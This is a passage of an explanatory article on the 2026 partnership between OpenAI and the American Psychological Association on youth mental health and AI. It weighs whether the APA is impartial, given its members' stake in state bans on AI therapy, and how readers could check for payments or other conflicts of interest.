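OpenAI announced its work with the APA on 6 August 2026, the first day of the APA's annual convention. According to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), the two had held a meeting earlier in the year with clinicians, researchers, educators and young people. They plan to write resources for parents, clinicians and school psychologists, including advice on recognising when someone relies too much on AI. They will also ask teenagers and families how they use AI.

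The APA's reason, Evans said in the announcement, is that it knows what responsible design for young people looks like and that the work will get that knowledge to "the people building these systems". Sara Johansen, who leads OpenAI's product policy on mental health, said that working with experts helps the company base its safeguards on evidence, and that AI should strengthen relationships and care without replacing them.

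OpenAI does not mention any payment between itself and the APA in the announcement, though there may have been one. It also does not say how long the arrangement lasts, whether OpenAI has to follow the APA's advice, or whether the APA can publish criticism without OpenAI's approval.

The relationship continued publicly on 5 October, when Evans spoke at an OpenAI forum on teenagers and AI moderated by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Langreo (2026) reported in *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* that panellists suggested ways to push the industry towards responsible products.

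### Is the APA impartial?

The APA represents more than 173,000 psychologists, students and affiliates, and chatbots might partly replace the care that psychologists are paid to provide. Other supporters of restrictions have openly raised concerns about jobs. A statement quoted in National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) gives protecting the jobs of behavioural health providers as one purpose of the Illinois law. NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada* says the social workers' association "led the charge" for that state's law, and lists the integrity of licensed professionals among the things at risk.

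Critics think this protection can also harm patients. Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the state could prematurely deny its residents a safe and effective new treatment. The trials of Therabot and Kai give that argument some support, at least for people with milder problems who cannot see a therapist.

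The APA asked for a ban on false credentials, insurance coverage of AI tools that add to care, and research into whether chatbots can help people on waiting lists. It has not asked for every state to copy Illinois, though that would benefit its members most and is what a profession trying only to keep out a competitor would want. In its June 2026 release, the APA quoted Evans as saying that AI tools have the potential to meet growing demand and improve outcomes.

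But Evans attached the condition that developers build such tools with mental health scientists. The 2025 advisory likewise calls for psychologists to be involved throughout development. The advice is sensible, since K-Bench and DistressBench both relied on clinicians to judge what a good reply looks like. It also creates paid work for psychologists, so the APA's members stand to gain both from chatbots that meet its standards and from keeping out those that don't.

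People whose income does not depend on therapy have reached similar conclusions. The Jed Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, supports independent research, protective default privacy settings and a ban on chatbots posing as therapists. In *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, the foundation goes further than the APA on one point, calling AI companions too risky for minors. Jed also advises technology companies, so it is not entirely outside the industry.

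Working with OpenAI gives the APA a chance to change a product with over a billion weekly users, far more than will ever read its guide. OpenAI benefits from the APA's reputation at a time when families and eight states are suing OpenAI over harm to users. The work may also make the APA slower to criticise OpenAI, particularly if it comes to depend on the company for money, data or invitations. Nothing published so far shows that this has happened.

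The guide is only a partial test because it came out in June, before the announcement but possibly after the joint meeting. It includes warnings about what companies do with users' data and about treating a chatbot as a friend. Readers will be able to check whether the resources for parents that the APA is writing with OpenAI include such warnings too.

Payments are harder to check. US tax-exempt organisations must make their annual returns public, which would show a large change in the APA's income, but the public versions usually omit donors' names. The APA and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing their agreement. In 2025 the APA asked for independent researchers to be free of conflicts of interest, and readers have reason to ask the same of the APA when it advises the public about OpenAI's product while working with the company.
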